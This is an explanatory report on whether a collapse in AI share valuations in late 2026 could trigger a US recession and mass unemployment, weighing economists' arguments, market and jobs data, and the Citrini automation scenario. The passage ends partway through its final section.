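# Recession risk from a collapse in AI valuations, and what it could mean for unemployment

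## What a collapse in AI valuations is and how it could reach jobs

A collapse in AI valuations would be a large and lasting fall in the market value of companies whose expected profits depend on artificial intelligence. These include chip makers such as Nvidia, cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, data-centre operators such as CoreWeave, and developers of AI models such as Anthropic. There is no official threshold for a collapse. Traders call a fall of 10 percent from the last peak a correction and a fall of 20 percent a bear market, and many such falls do little harm to the wider economy. People who worry about an AI collapse usually have in mind something closer to the crash of 2000 to 2002, when the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost more than three quarters of its value.

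Much of the public argument is about whether AI shares are in a bubble, meaning that their prices are higher than reasonable forecasts of future profit support. Economists can rarely settle this in advance, because it depends on profits nobody has earned yet. But a large fall in prices could reduce employment whether or not there was a bubble. Prices can fall a long way because the old forecasts were unreasonable or because reasonable forecasts changed, and a household whose retirement account has shrunk is in much the same position either way.

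### How expected profit sets a share price

A share is a claim on part of a company's future profits. A dollar expected in ten years is worth less than a dollar today, partly because today's dollar could earn interest in the meantime and partly because the future dollar may never arrive. Investors therefore reduce, or discount, the value of future profits by a percentage for each year they must wait. This percentage, called the discount rate, is the interest rate on safe government bonds plus an extra return for bearing risk.

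Suppose profit grows at the same rate every year for ever. Next year's profit then counts as profit / (1 + discount rate). Each later year's profit, once discounted, equals the one before it multiplied by (1 + growth rate) / (1 + discount rate). As long as the discount rate is higher than the growth rate, this endless series adds up to a single fraction:

price = profit / (discount rate − growth rate)

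If a company will make a profit of 3 next year, and investors use a discount rate of 8 percent and expect growth of 5 percent, its price is 3 / (0.08 − 0.05), or 100. If they instead expect growth of 4 percent, the price falls to 3 / (0.08 − 0.04), or 75. The company loses a quarter of its value even though next year's profit is still 3 and its operations haven't changed.

The loss is this large because the bottom of the fraction was small to begin with. A company with the same profit but expected growth of only 2 percent would be worth 50, and the same one-point downgrade would take it to about 43, a loss of 14 percent. Companies priced for fast growth, as AI companies are, therefore lose a larger share of their value from the same downgrade.

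With everything else unchanged, the value also falls from 100 to 75 if the discount rate rises from 8 to 9 percent, or if profit drops from 3 to 2.25. The three terms are a good guide to what can go wrong, although real valuations are more complicated. No company grows at one rate forever, and analysts usually forecast some fast years followed by slow ones. A company that still loses money has no profit to put in the numerator, so its whole price depends on profits expected in later years.

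### Four causes of a fall

AI may prove less useful than investors hoped. Businesses might try it, find that the savings are small and decide not to buy more, which would lower expected growth. In its April 2026 *World Economic Outlook*, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) listed a reassessment of AI profits among the main risks to the world economy and warned that it could reduce investment and trigger an abrupt correction in financial markets.

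AI may also work as well as promised and still earn little for the companies that sell it. The IMF said that stiffer competition could lower the markups investors expect "even if productivity gains are realized". A markup is the gap between what a product costs to supply and what it sells for. NPR's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026) cites the technology analyst Benedict Evans on how this could happen. Several companies offer models of similar ability and undercut one another on price until little profit remains to cover the enormous cost of building and running the models. Shareholders then lose much as they would if AI disappointed, but workers face a different future because their employers can buy capable AI cheaply.

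AI valuations may fall because interest rates rise or financing becomes scarce, even if nobody changes their mind about the technology. Mark Zandi of Moody's Analytics made this case in October 2026, as *Suddenly, Wall Street is worried that the U.S. economy is more ‘vulnerable’* (Edwards, 2026) reported. He argued that a higher cost of capital makes each data centre more expensive to build, and that falling valuations make it harder to raise the money for the next one. If rates stayed where they were for more than a quarter or two, he thought, AI might be "the part of the economy that breaks". On this account, a decline in valuations can lead to further declines.

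The last cause is a political, legal or company-specific shock. In the US midterm elections of November 2026, for example, candidates who wanted to slow data centre construction won at both federal and state level. In the same month Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his post in a scandal and then got it back, while facing scrutiny over advanced Nvidia chips that had ended up in China. A political shock can lower expected growth for the whole sector. Trouble at a single company need not spread, but Nvidia was approaching a market value of $6 trillion in early October, and trouble at a company that large affects the whole market.

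These causes can arrive together, and they are hard to tell apart from prices alone. All of them can turn 100 into 75.

### The routes from share prices to jobs

A fall in share prices leads to job losses only if it causes someone to spend less, which could happen in three main ways.

One way a collapse in AI valuations could reach jobs is through household spending. Kathy Bostjancic, chief economist at the insurer Nationwide, explained in Marketplace's *How a falling stock market could dent consumer spending* (2026) that people who own shares feel richer when prices rise and save less of their income. A slump would make them more cautious. Economists call this the wealth effect and usually measure it in cents of yearly spending per dollar of wealth gained or lost.

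A collapse in AI valuations could also reach jobs through business investment. AI companies that can no longer raise money on good terms build fewer data centres and order fewer chips, and the loss of confidence may spread to firms with no connection to AI. Jeffrey Korzenik of Fifth Third Commercial Bank gave Marketplace the example of a manufacturer that puts off buying robots, though he said only a serious decline in the market would have a big impact on spending.

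The remaining route is credit. When the price of an asset falls, the debt that paid for it stays the same size. Borrowers struggle to repay, and lenders take losses and then lend less to everybody else. AI-related companies have been borrowing hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres and the power equipment to run them, according to NPR.

### Recession, unemployment and the arithmetic between them

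A recession is a significant fall in economic activity that is spread across the economy and lasts more than a few months. In the United States, a committee of academics at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organisation, decides when recessions begin and end. The committee weighs depth, spread and duration together and does not apply the popular rule of two consecutive quarters of falling output. It works slowly, and did not announce until December 2008 that a recession had started in December 2007. Even a deep slump would not obviously meet the definition if it were confined to chip makers and data-centre builders.

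The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force, which is everyone who has a job or is looking for one. To count as unemployed in the US figures, a person must normally have no job, be available for work and have looked for work in the past four weeks. Someone who stops looking no longer counts as unemployed or as part of the labour force, so the rate can fall even in a month when employers cut jobs.

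Gross layoffs count every worker whom an employer dismisses. A headline about a company cutting 10,000 posts is about gross layoffs. Net job losses are what remains after subtracting hiring. In the United States, employers lay off well over a million people a month even in good years, but total employment usually grows because employers hire more people than leave. Unemployment can therefore rise without a wave of layoffs if employers stop hiring while people keep entering the labour force.

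Two rules of thumb connect a drop in spending to a rise in unemployment. The multiplier is the total change in output that follows from an initial one-dollar change in spending. It can exceed one because when a company spends less on a data centre, an electrician earns less and then spends less at a restaurant. It can be less than one if, for example, much of the lost spending would have gone on imports or the central bank cuts interest rates in response. Under Okun's law, US unemployment rises about half a percentage point for each percentage point that output falls below its trend.

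Because the rule measures output against its trend, it can imply higher unemployment even when output doesn't fall. If an economy that normally grows by 2 percent a year stands still for a year, its output ends up 2 percent below trend, and the rule implies unemployment about one percentage point higher.

To illustrate the two rules with some invented numbers, suppose falling share prices lead households and companies to cut their combined spending by $200 billion a year, and the multiplier is 1.5. Output would fall by $300 billion, or about 1 percent of a US economy of somewhat over $30 trillion. Unemployment would rise by about half a point, or roughly 850,000 people. That would be painful, but much less severe than the 2008 recession.

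"Mass unemployment" has no official threshold, so here it means a rise in joblessness on the scale of 2008 to 2010, when the US rate reached 10 percent. Reaching that rate from the 4 percent of November 2026 would be a rise of six points, or about ten million more people out of work. By Okun's law, this would require output to fall 12 percent below trend, a gap of more than $3.5 trillion. The actual gap could be smaller, since unemployment in 2008 and 2009 rose by more than the law predicted. Even so, a sizeable spending cut would fall far short of causing mass unemployment, and anyone who argues that an AI crash would cause it has to explain where the rest of the lost output would come from.

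### The market in early December 2026

AI companies make up an unusually large part of the US stock market. The usual measure of that market is the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies weighted by market value. In October 2026, J.P. Morgan found that 42 AI-related companies had produced around two thirds of the index's price gains since early 2024, NPR reported. *Eye on the Market Outlook 2026*, written by the bank's strategist Michael Cembalest at the start of the year, reported that a group of 42 such companies had accounted for 65 to 75 percent of the index's profits and capital spending since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

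Bianco (2026), in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, found that 41 companies from Cembalest's classification made up 48.68 percent of the index's total market value on 11 October. Among the earlier booms Bianco compares, only the nineteenth-century railways reached a higher concentration. The list is broad, with eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment alongside 29 companies that deal in AI directly, and Bianco concedes that no such list is perfect. The index is also highly concentrated by a measure that doesn't depend on what counts as AI. Its ten largest companies made up roughly 38 percent of it in July 2026, more than in the dot-com era, according to Chase's *Economic outlook*.

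AI shares make up about half of the index, so a 10 percent fall in them lowers the whole index by about 5 percent even if every other share holds its price. A similar fall happened in the autumn. The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq both closed at record highs on 6 October, and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026) attributed the rally to continued strength across the AI sector. Nine days later, selling in technology shares had spread to South Korea, where the main index fell 8 percent and trading halted for a time. The worst US session came on 20 November, when the S&P 500 fell 3.7 percent, which put it in a correction, and Nvidia fell 13.8 percent (Troise and Veiga, *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*, 2026). Anthropic, which had gone public the day before, fell 9.1 percent.

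Prices then recovered part of the loss. The Korea Times' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) describes investors alternating between bargain-hunting and worry about AI's costs, borrowing and returns. AI shares fell sharply again on 4 December, as Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reported, and the indexes ended about where they had been a week earlier.

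| Close | S&P 500 | Change from 6 October | Nasdaq | Change from 6 October | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | 7,818.93 | – | 27,599.79 | – | Xinhua |
| 20 November | 6,910.39 | −11.6% | 22,617.73 | −18.1% | Troise and Veiga |
| 27 November | 7,298.34 | −6.7% | 24,129.50 | −12.6% | The Korea Times |
| 4 December | 7,297.07 | −6.7% | 24,186.78 | −12.4% | Xinhua |

By 4 December, the S&P 500 had regained about two fifths of what it had lost by 20 November, and the Nasdaq a little under a third. This is a correction with a partial rebound, not yet a collapse in any ordinary sense. Some companies have fared far worse than these indexes, and Oracle's shares stood at their lowest in more than three years.

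It is unclear which of the four causes was at work. Market commentators named all of them, and same-day explanations of share prices deserve some suspicion. Investors seem to have been marking down AI rather than the economy as a whole. Most shares outside technology rose on 20 November while AI shares were plunging, and on 4 December, with an hour of trading left, more members of the S&P 500 had gained than lost, as Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) noted. Long-term interest rates were also lower than at the peak. The yield on ten-year US government bonds was at least 5.28 percent throughout 6 October and about 5 percent on 4 December. Rising yields on safe bonds therefore cannot explain the fall over the whole period, although fear of further rate increases by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, may have added to it, as may higher borrowing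 costs for AI companies.

That leaves doubts about profit, and the political and corporate shocks of November. The news on 4 December concerned profit. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had annualised revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November, according to media reports cited by Xinhua. That was almost unchanged from the end of September and almost a fifth below the company's plan for the fourth quarter. The shortfall could reflect disappointing technology, with customers wanting less AI than OpenAI expected, or fierce competition, with customers buying it from other companies.

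### The US economy in early December 2026

The wider economy shows little sign of a recession so far. Output grew at an annual pace of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, according to CBS News' *Why are investors freaking out even as the U.S. economy surges?*. But that quarter ended in September, before share prices peaked, so the figure cannot reflect the sell-off. Consumer sentiment in November is better evidence of the sell-off's effect. The University of Michigan's index rose sharply that month, when AI shares did worst, and consumers gave cheaper petrol as one of the reasons.

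The labour market is harder to interpret. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added that month, when economists had expected a gain of 85,000 to 90,000, and that the Labor Department lowered its earlier figures for September and October by a total of 78,000. Yet the unemployment rate fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent, the lowest since January 2025, with 6.9 million people unemployed. The labour force shrank by 178,000, and James Knightley, chief international economist at the bank ING, attributed the lower rate more to people leaving the workforce than to new jobs.

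One month of job losses is weak evidence, and Dean Baker of the Center for Economic and Policy Research read the figures more calmly in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). Job growth averaged 47,000 a month over the latest three months. By most estimates that is enough to keep unemployment from rising, because net immigration is near zero and the labour force is hardly growing. The November losses were mainly in transport and warehousing, government and retail. Construction, where a halt to data-centre building would probably show early, was one of the few areas that Knightley found encouraging.

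In October, Zandi worried about hiring, which he called "moribund". By his count, payroll growth outside health care had been essentially zero over the previous year. Low hiring does no visible harm while few people lose their jobs. But if layoffs rose, the people dismissed would find few openings, and layoffs would turn into net job losses faster than when hiring is brisk. Monetary policy was not easing either. On 4 December, traders saw about a 95 percent chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates again at its meeting on 8 and 9 December.

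## Two views on whether a collapse would cause a recession

Economists on both sides agree that a collapse in AI valuations would reduce household spending and slow the building of data centres. An economy that grows by 2 or 3 percent a year can lose a good deal of spending and still grow, only more slowly, so they disagree about whether the total loss would be large enough to make the US economy shrink.

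### The case that a recession is likely

Dean Baker read November's job losses calmly, but he is much more worried about share prices. Baker (2026), in *Mysteries of the AI Bubble*, argued that a collapse would almost certainly push the economy into recession. His argument has four premises:

1. Share prices fall a long way. Baker supposes that the US market loses 30 percent of its value, or about $24 trillion.
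2. Households spend less as a result. At the conventional estimate of 3 cents a year for each dollar lost, they would cut their spending by $720 billion, a little over 2 percent of US output.
3. The AI building boom ends at the same time.
4. Nothing else grows fast enough to fill the gap.

Baker leaves the last premise unsaid, though his conclusion doesn't follow without it.

The 30 percent fall is an example, not a forecast. Baker points out that the market lost half its value when the technology bubble burst, but a 30 percent fall would still be very large. AI companies make up about half of the S&P 500, so their shares would have to lose about 60 percent to bring the index down by 30 percent on their own, or about half their value if other shares lost 10 percent. On 4 December the index was less than 7 percent below its peak.

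The 3-cent figure is also disputed. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, thinks it has been closer to one cent since the pandemic, which would reduce the spending cut to $240 billion.

Baker doesn't estimate the size of the building boom, but it is about as large as the spending cut he describes. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a report published by Vanderbilt University, put the capital spending that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle expected for 2026 at about $700 billion. The boom matters to the argument because a cut of 2 percent would only stall an economy growing by 2 percent, so something else would also have to fall for output to shrink.

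Investment and share prices would probably fall together because, as Mark Zandi argued in October, lower valuations make it harder to raise money for the next data centre. The industry also depends on very few customers. Scott Galloway of New York University has warned that demand for trillions of dollars of AI infrastructure increasingly comes from just OpenAI and Anthropic, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前SEC主席重磅研判：AI确是泡沫，或在2028年大选前破裂并引发衰退* (2026). If those two companies spent less, chip makers, data-centre operators and lenders would all suffer at once.

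Gita Gopinath, the IMF's second in command until August 2025, gave reasons for Baker's unstated premise. In an article for *The Economist* that autumn, which Ara (2025) reprinted, she argued that governments would find it harder to soften a crash than they did in 2000. Record government debt would limit any stimulus, tariffs and export controls were already slowing growth, and political pressure on the Federal Reserve could weaken investors' trust in the dollar.

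Gopinath also estimated that a fall as steep as the dot-com crash would cost American households more than $20 trillion, about 70 percent of a year's US output. She calculated that this could lower consumption growth by 3.5 percentage points and output growth by 2 points, not counting any decline in investment. Investors outside the United States could lose more than $15 trillion, about a fifth of the rest of the world's annual output. In the dot-com crash they lost roughly $4 trillion in today's money, less than a tenth of the rest of the world's output at the time.

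Those foreign losses would hurt the US economy, because people abroad who have lost money buy fewer American goods. In past crises the dollar has usually risen, which raised the value of foreigners' remaining US assets in their own currencies. Gopinath doubted that this would happen again, because the dollar had fallen in 2025 even though economists had good reason to expect tariffs and government borrowing to strengthen it.

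Her separate totals also point to a weakness in Baker's arithmetic. He applies his 3 cents to the whole $24 trillion, although foreigners own part of the US market and spend mostly elsewhere.

*The Economist* reached a similar conclusion from a smaller estimate. In an article published in The Nightly as *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand could spark*, it calculated that a dot-com-sized fall in stocks would reduce American households' net worth by 8 percent. By one rule of thumb, spending would then drop by 1.6 percent of output, which *The Economist* thought was enough to cause a recession because the labour market was already weak. It expected the loss of AI investment to matter far less, since much of the money pays for chips from Taiwan. On this account, a recession could follow even if Baker is wrong about the importance of the building boom.

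Zandi is concerned about how much consumer spending depends on the richest households. According to a note he wrote in June, reported in *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy* (Pringle, 2026), the top fifth of households accounted for 60 percent of consumer spending, up from 50 percent in the years before the internet bubble, and owned almost 90 percent of shares and mutual funds. Their spending rose by 4 percent after inflation in the year to March 2026, while everyone else's did not rise. A fall in share prices would therefore hit the only group whose spending was growing.

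Zandi called parts of the market "overvalued, bordering on speculative", but he thought calling the whole market a bubble was an overstatement. His figures imply that most Americans would lose little wealth directly in a crash. A crash would affect them mainly through their jobs.

### How borrowing can make a bust worse

Most of this argument would hold without any borrowing, but a bust can do much more damage when people have borrowed to take part in the boom. The economist Charles Kindleberger described how this happens in *Manias, Panics, and Crashes* (1978), drawing on Hyman Minsky's theory. NPR applied their account to AI in October 2026.

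The sequence often starts with a real change, such as a new technology that promises to create great wealth. Investors have good reason to buy, but they become too optimistic. Many borrow to make larger bets, which pushes prices even higher. Rising prices make the loans look safe, so lenders relax their standards.

Minsky emphasised that the mix of borrowers changes during a long boom. Early on, most earn enough to pay the interest and gradually repay the loan. Later, more can pay only the interest and must keep replacing old loans with new ones. Towards the end, some cannot even pay the interest and count on selling the asset for more than it cost. These borrowers can fail as soon as prices stop rising.

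Suppose a company buys a data centre for 100, using 20 of its own money and 80 it has borrowed. If the data centre's value falls to 75, the company has lost its whole 20, and the lender cannot get the full 80 back by selling it. If the company had used only its own money, it would have lost 25 and no lender would have lost anything.

A collapse in AI valuations could cause a recession even if the technology succeeds. Railways transformed the American economy, but the collapse of the railway boom still led to the Panic of 1873. Not every technology boom ends in a financial crisis, however. NPR noted that the dot-com boom relied less on debt, which helped keep the recession that followed relatively mild.

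Gary Gensler, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main regulator of US financial markets, from 2021 to 2025, told CNN in November 2026 that AI was "already a bubble" (Wilkins, 2026, *Former SEC Chairman Gary Gensler Says AI Is "Already a Bubble"*). He thinks AI is following the pattern in which investors pay for new infrastructure before the revenue arrives, and at some point the spending levels off and then shrinks.

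According to 凤凰网's account of the interview, Gensler said that big technology companies were spending five times as much in 2026 as three years earlier. He thought lenders had lent too much, too quickly, and that circular financing and debts kept off company balance sheets were hiding how much they could lose. In circular financing, a supplier invests in or lends to a customer that then buys the supplier's products. He expected the largest technology companies to survive but warned of bankruptcies among neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that borrow heavily to rent out computing power to AI developers.

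Gensler expects a recession to begin before the presidential election of November 2028. He thinks it will be like the one after the dot-com crash and milder than that of 2008, a less dire forecast than some headlines about it suggest. He is more confident that a downturn will come than about how bad it will be. On his own website he gave a slightly later window. Power and Consequences (2026), in *Agents of Tech*, quotes him as expecting "some breakage" in the next 18 to 30 months, or between May 2028 and May 2029.

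His case relies heavily on history, and the booms he cites (railways, electricity and the internet) all ended badly. They show that a useful technology can produce a bust, but they are weaker evidence of how often this happens and little help in predicting when.

### The case that the damage would be limited

Menzie Chinn, an economist at the University of Wisconsin, argued in Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) that a fall in AI valuations would slow growth without turning it negative. He first noted that much of the money companies spend on AI equipment goes abroad, so imports would fall along with investment. If a dollar of each has about the same knock-on effect on the rest of the economy, he reasoned, the end of the boom would change US output little.

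That leaves household spending. Chinn assumed, as a benchmark rather than a forecast, that shares would lose about $3 trillion in value in the fourth quarter and not recover. He cited an estimate that households change their spending by 2.7 cents for each dollar change in their share wealth. Consumption had grown by 2.5 percent in the year to September, and he concluded that growth would stay positive even after the loss of wealth if nothing else changed.

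Chinn and Baker are therefore considering falls of very different sizes. At 2.7 cents on the dollar, a $3 trillion loss would reduce yearly spending by about $80 billion, or a quarter of 1 percent of US output, and Baker's $24 trillion would reduce it by about $650 billion. Household consumption makes up roughly two thirds of US output, so the larger cut would be nearly 3 percent of consumption, more than its 2.5 percent growth. Chinn's margin is enough to cover the fall he considered, but probably not Baker's.

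Chinn had doubts of his own and concluded, "So who knows." He wrote that a disorderly adjustment in financial markets would probably raise uncertainty, which itself reduces spending.

He also described continued growth as "a sort of consensus", linking to an analysis by the investment research company Morningstar. One link is weak evidence of a consensus, especially when Gopinath, Gensler and *The Economist* had all said otherwise. But Morningstar's figures help explain why forecasters might agree with him. Its second-quarter *US Economic Outlook* (2026) put AI investment's contribution to growth in 2025 at only 0.4 percent. Morningstar projected that AI capital spending would slow in 2027 and acknowledged that this would weaken one of the main drivers of recent growth. It called monetary policy the "critical stabilizing lever" in that event, so its relatively calm outlook depends partly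 on what the Federal Reserve does.

Ed Yardeni, president of Yardeni Research, doubts that prices will fall that far. 凤凰网 reported in mid-November, two days before the worst trading session of the autumn, that he saw the drop in AI shares as a possible pullback and not the start of a crash. He argued that worries about high valuations help to stop prices from rising too far. He also noted that chip makers' shares were cheaper relative to their profits than the market as a whole, unlike technology shares in 1999 and 2000. The comparison is fair, but chip makers' profits come largely from the building boom, so shares that look cheap against this year's profits could look expensive if orders fell.

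The IMF's position has been harder to place in either camp. In October 2025 it listed the end of the AI boom among the greatest risks to the world economy, according to GlobalMarkets' *US and world economy at risk from AI bust* (2025). Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, the IMF's chief economist at the time, said the surge in technology investment had "echoes" of the dot-com boom. But he was less worried about the financial system, saying that month that the links through debt were small, so a crash would hurt shareholders but not necessarily spread to banks.

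The IMF has since become more worried about that possibility. In November 2026 its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, described the world economy as "standing on one leg, on the AI leg", and warned that a wobble could lead to "financial stability troubles", as Wilkins reported. She did not forecast a recession, but the facts behind Gourinchas's reassurance had changed, because AI companies had since borrowed heavily. By June 2026 AI accounted for nearly half of all new investment-grade bonds, which are bonds from borrowers that rating agencies consider fairly safe, according to Fortune (2026).

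### Where the two views part

Some of the disagreement is simply about how far prices would fall. Even if everyone agreed on that, four disputes would remain.

One question is how much households cut spending when their wealth falls. Baker and Chinn use almost the same figure, so the main challenge on this point comes from Furman. If he is right that households now cut spending by one cent, not three, for each dollar of wealth they lose, even a very large fall in AI valuations might not reduce spending enough to cause a recession by itself.

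Economists also disagree about how much AI investment adds to domestic output. Marieke Blom, chief economist at ING, told GlobalMarkets in October 2025 that about a third of US growth was related to AI capital spending. With growth of 2 percent, that would be about 0.7 percentage points, well above Morningstar's figure. The contribution is hard to measure partly because it is unclear how much of the equipment is imported, which the Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* calls "an open and important question". The institute considers the effect of share prices on household spending even more important.

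A third dispute is over who would bear the losses on debt. If they fell mainly on the shareholders of large, profitable companies, the financial system could absorb them more easily. If they fell on lenders that had themselves borrowed money, other businesses could also struggle to get credit. Zhang Tao of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, has warned that a correction could unwind "much faster than previous banking crisis episodes", Fortune reported. He said this was because much of the financing comes through hedge funds and private credit funds, which regulators supervise less closely than banks. In *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, Patterson and Mallaby cited a Bank of America survey in which almost 40 percent of fund managers named AI capital spending by hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, as the most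 likely source of a panic in the debt market. The survey did not measure how much lenders would lose. In *AI briefing*, a paper for the Economic Policy Institute, Bivens judged the effects of fragile financing "a lot harder to assess" than the direct effects on spending.

The remaining dispute is over how much policymakers could do in response. Morningstar looks to the Federal Reserve to steady the economy, while Gopinath expected governments to have less room to act than in 2000. In early December 2026 the Fed was still raising interest rates. Higher rates give it more room to cut in a crash, but officials worried about inflation may be slow to do so.

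## Three views on whether contraction or automation would cost the jobs

Economists debating a recession mostly treat AI as a financial bet and a source of construction work. AI can also do some people's work, so unemployment could rise around an AI bust for reasons that have little to do with share prices.

There are three main accounts of how the job losses would happen. In the first, falling valuations shrink spending and credit, and employers cut staff because they have lost sales or funding. In the second, AI replaces workers first, and the market falls later because those workers spend less and cannot repay their loans. In the third, falling valuations cause a recession, which pushes employers to automate faster. The cause matters for workers because jobs lost to weak demand can return when demand recovers, but employers have little reason to bring back jobs they have automated.

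### Job losses from shrinking demand and credit

An employer who loses sales can cut staff without any new technology. A restaurant with fewer customers needs fewer waiters, and a contractor whose data-centre project loses its financing has no work for its electricians. AI can do neither job, so a contraction can eliminate jobs in far more trades than automation can. It can do so even if valuations collapsed because AI fell short of expectations.

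A contraction can also eliminate jobs faster than automation. To save money after two bad quarters, a company only has to decide whom to dismiss, whereas replacing staff with AI means choosing a system, connecting it to the company's data, reorganising the work and settling who is responsible for mistakes.

Employers that rely on outside funding have the least time to adjust. Blumenfeld reported in *Challenger Report* (2026) that American non-profits announced 22,487 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, nearly four times as many as in all of 2024. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts such announcements, said that non-profits depend on grants, government money and donations and have little to cut except staff. AI start-ups that depend on investors' money would be in a similar position after a crash.

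A contraction would also make automation harder on workers. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) argues that other sectors can add more jobs than technology removes, as long as total spending in the economy holds up. In a slump, spending falls, and people who lose their jobs to AI struggle to find new ones.

### Automation first: the Citrini scenario

The best-known account in which automation comes first is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which the investment research firm Citrini Research wrote with Alap Shah and published in February 2026. It is a thought experiment in the form of a memo from June 2028 looking back on a disaster. Citrini and Shah wrote that they were certain some of it would not happen.

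The story starts in 2026 with companies replacing programmers, consultants and managers with AI agents. One company cuts its spending on employees from $100 million a year to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. White-collar vacancies collapse, while those in construction, health care and the trades hold up fairly well.

Laid-off professionals then cut their spending or take worse jobs. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and people like her push down wages for existing drivers. Professionals who still have jobs save more in case they are next. Companies that sell to consumers lose sales and buy more AI to protect their profits, which leads to further layoffs. The economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027.

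In this scenario, loan losses follow because private credit funds have lent heavily to software companies whose revenue AI is now destroying. In September 2027 Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, breaks the terms of a $5 billion loan. Life insurers have put their customers' savings into similar loans, so regulators tighten the rules on how much capital insurers must hold against them. Markets crash in November. By mid-2028 homeowners with excellent credit are struggling with their mortgages, and house prices in San Francisco have fallen 11 percent in a year. Unemployment is 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 has lost 38 percent, according to the summary in Lichtenberg's *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026).

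In Citrini's scenario, mass unemployment causes share prices to fall. AI companies thrive for most of the scenario. Nvidia is still reporting record revenue while the rest of the economy deteriorates, and the largest cloud companies are spending $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centres. If AI shares crashed first, events would differ from Citrini's scenario from the start.

By the autumn of 2026, actual unemployment was already lower than in the scenario. In the scenario, US job openings fall below 5.5 million in October, with about 1.7 unemployed people per opening, which implies roughly nine million unemployed. The actual number of unemployed people in November was 6.9 million.

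One of Citrini's central figures is also hard to reproduce. Citrini says a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment would reduce discretionary (nonessential) spending by 3 to 4 percent. But it puts white-collar workers' share of that spending at about 75 percent, so if a typical 2 percent of them stopped such spending altogether, the total would fall by only 1.5 percent. The rest would have to come from layoffs concentrated among the highest earners and from caution among people who still have jobs. Both are plausible, but Citrini does not estimate the size of either.

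### Where the saved wages would go

Most economic criticism of the scenario concerns the money that companies stop paying in wages. Citrini's example company spends $30 million less on employees, but all of that money still goes to someone. AI suppliers receive half, and the company can keep the other half as profit or use it to lower its prices.

Frank Flight, a strategist at the trading firm Citadel Securities, argued in its *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) that the recipients would invest the money, spend it or pay it in tax. Owners of capital spend a smaller share of extra income than workers do, but they still spend some. In Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen argued more bluntly that if AI companies are earning enormous revenue, customers must be able to afford what the companies sell.

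Flight added that output cannot rise while total spending collapses, because national accounts treat the two as measures of the same total. This contradicts Citrini's claim that "the output is still there" but no longer reaches households. But the scenario's recession is still possible, because output per worker can rise while output falls if employment falls faster.

Whether lower spending by owners could shrink the economy is a question Alex Imas took up in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*. In his simplest model, households buy a certain amount whatever their income, which he calls baseline consumption, and spend part of each dollar they earn on top of that. Output then settles at

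output = baseline consumption / (1 − share of each dollar of income spent)

Imas supposes that workers spend 90 cents of each dollar they receive and owners spend 20 cents. If workers receive 60 percent of income and owners receive the rest, average spending is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62 cents per dollar. With baseline consumption of 38, output is 38 / (1 − 0.62), or 100.

Now AI cuts the workers' share to 5 percent and prices by 30 percent. People already have most of what they want, so baseline consumption rises only to 40. The average amount spent of each dollar drops to 23.5 cents, and output falls to 40 / (1 − 0.235), or about 52. The economy could produce far more than before but produces about half as much, because too few people with money want to buy.

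Imas thinks an outcome like this is unlikely, partly because wages would have to collapse. By his own numbers, though, they would not have to fall very far, since output drops below 100 once the workers' share is under about 57 percent. Output falls in the model because people buy only a little more when prices fall and nobody invests what the owners save. When Imas adds investment, it has to rise from 15 percent of output to more than 50 percent to fill the gap, and output still falls if interest rates cannot go low enough to produce that rise. Ten-year government bonds yielded about 5 percent in early December 2026, so rates had much further to fall than they did in the 2010s. Imas also expects people to find new things to want and governments to step in before the economy shrinks.

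Flight and Cowen also doubt Citrini's scenario because falling prices would let the same income buy more. But cheaper software doesn't lower a mortgage payment. A household that has lost half its pay may still default even if many things cost less, and the crisis in that scenario spreads mainly through defaults.

Flight predicts that democratic governments will respond with regulation and public money long before most workers have been replaced. In Citrini's scenario, the government relies heavily on taxing wages, so its revenue falls just as it needs to pay out more. Federal revenue is 12 percent below forecast in early 2028, while politicians argue about what to do.

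Flight also questioned how quickly AI would replace workers. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, and survey data showed little change in how many people used AI at work every day. He added that mass automation would need far more computing power. If demand drove the price of computing above the wage of the worker it would replace, the company would keep the worker. His data are from February 2026 and show little about how quickly companies have adopted AI since. A collapse in AI valuations might also weaken the limit on computing power, because a glut of half-empty data centres would make computing cheap.

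Even if the critics are right about total spending, workers could still do badly. Lichtenberg describes the "Engels' pause", the decades around 1800 when British output per person grew while wages stagnated. Robert Allen, the economist who named it, thinks a similar pause began in Britain and the United States in the early 1970s. Cowen himself wrote that he was not promising everyone a happy ending.

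### A bust that speeds up automation

Greg Rosalsky described the combined account for NPR in October 2026 and called it the "AI double whammy". In this account, an AI bust causes a recession, and businesses that need to cut costs replace some of their workers with AI instead of hiring them back later. He based this on research showing that most job losses from earlier waves of automation happened around recessions.

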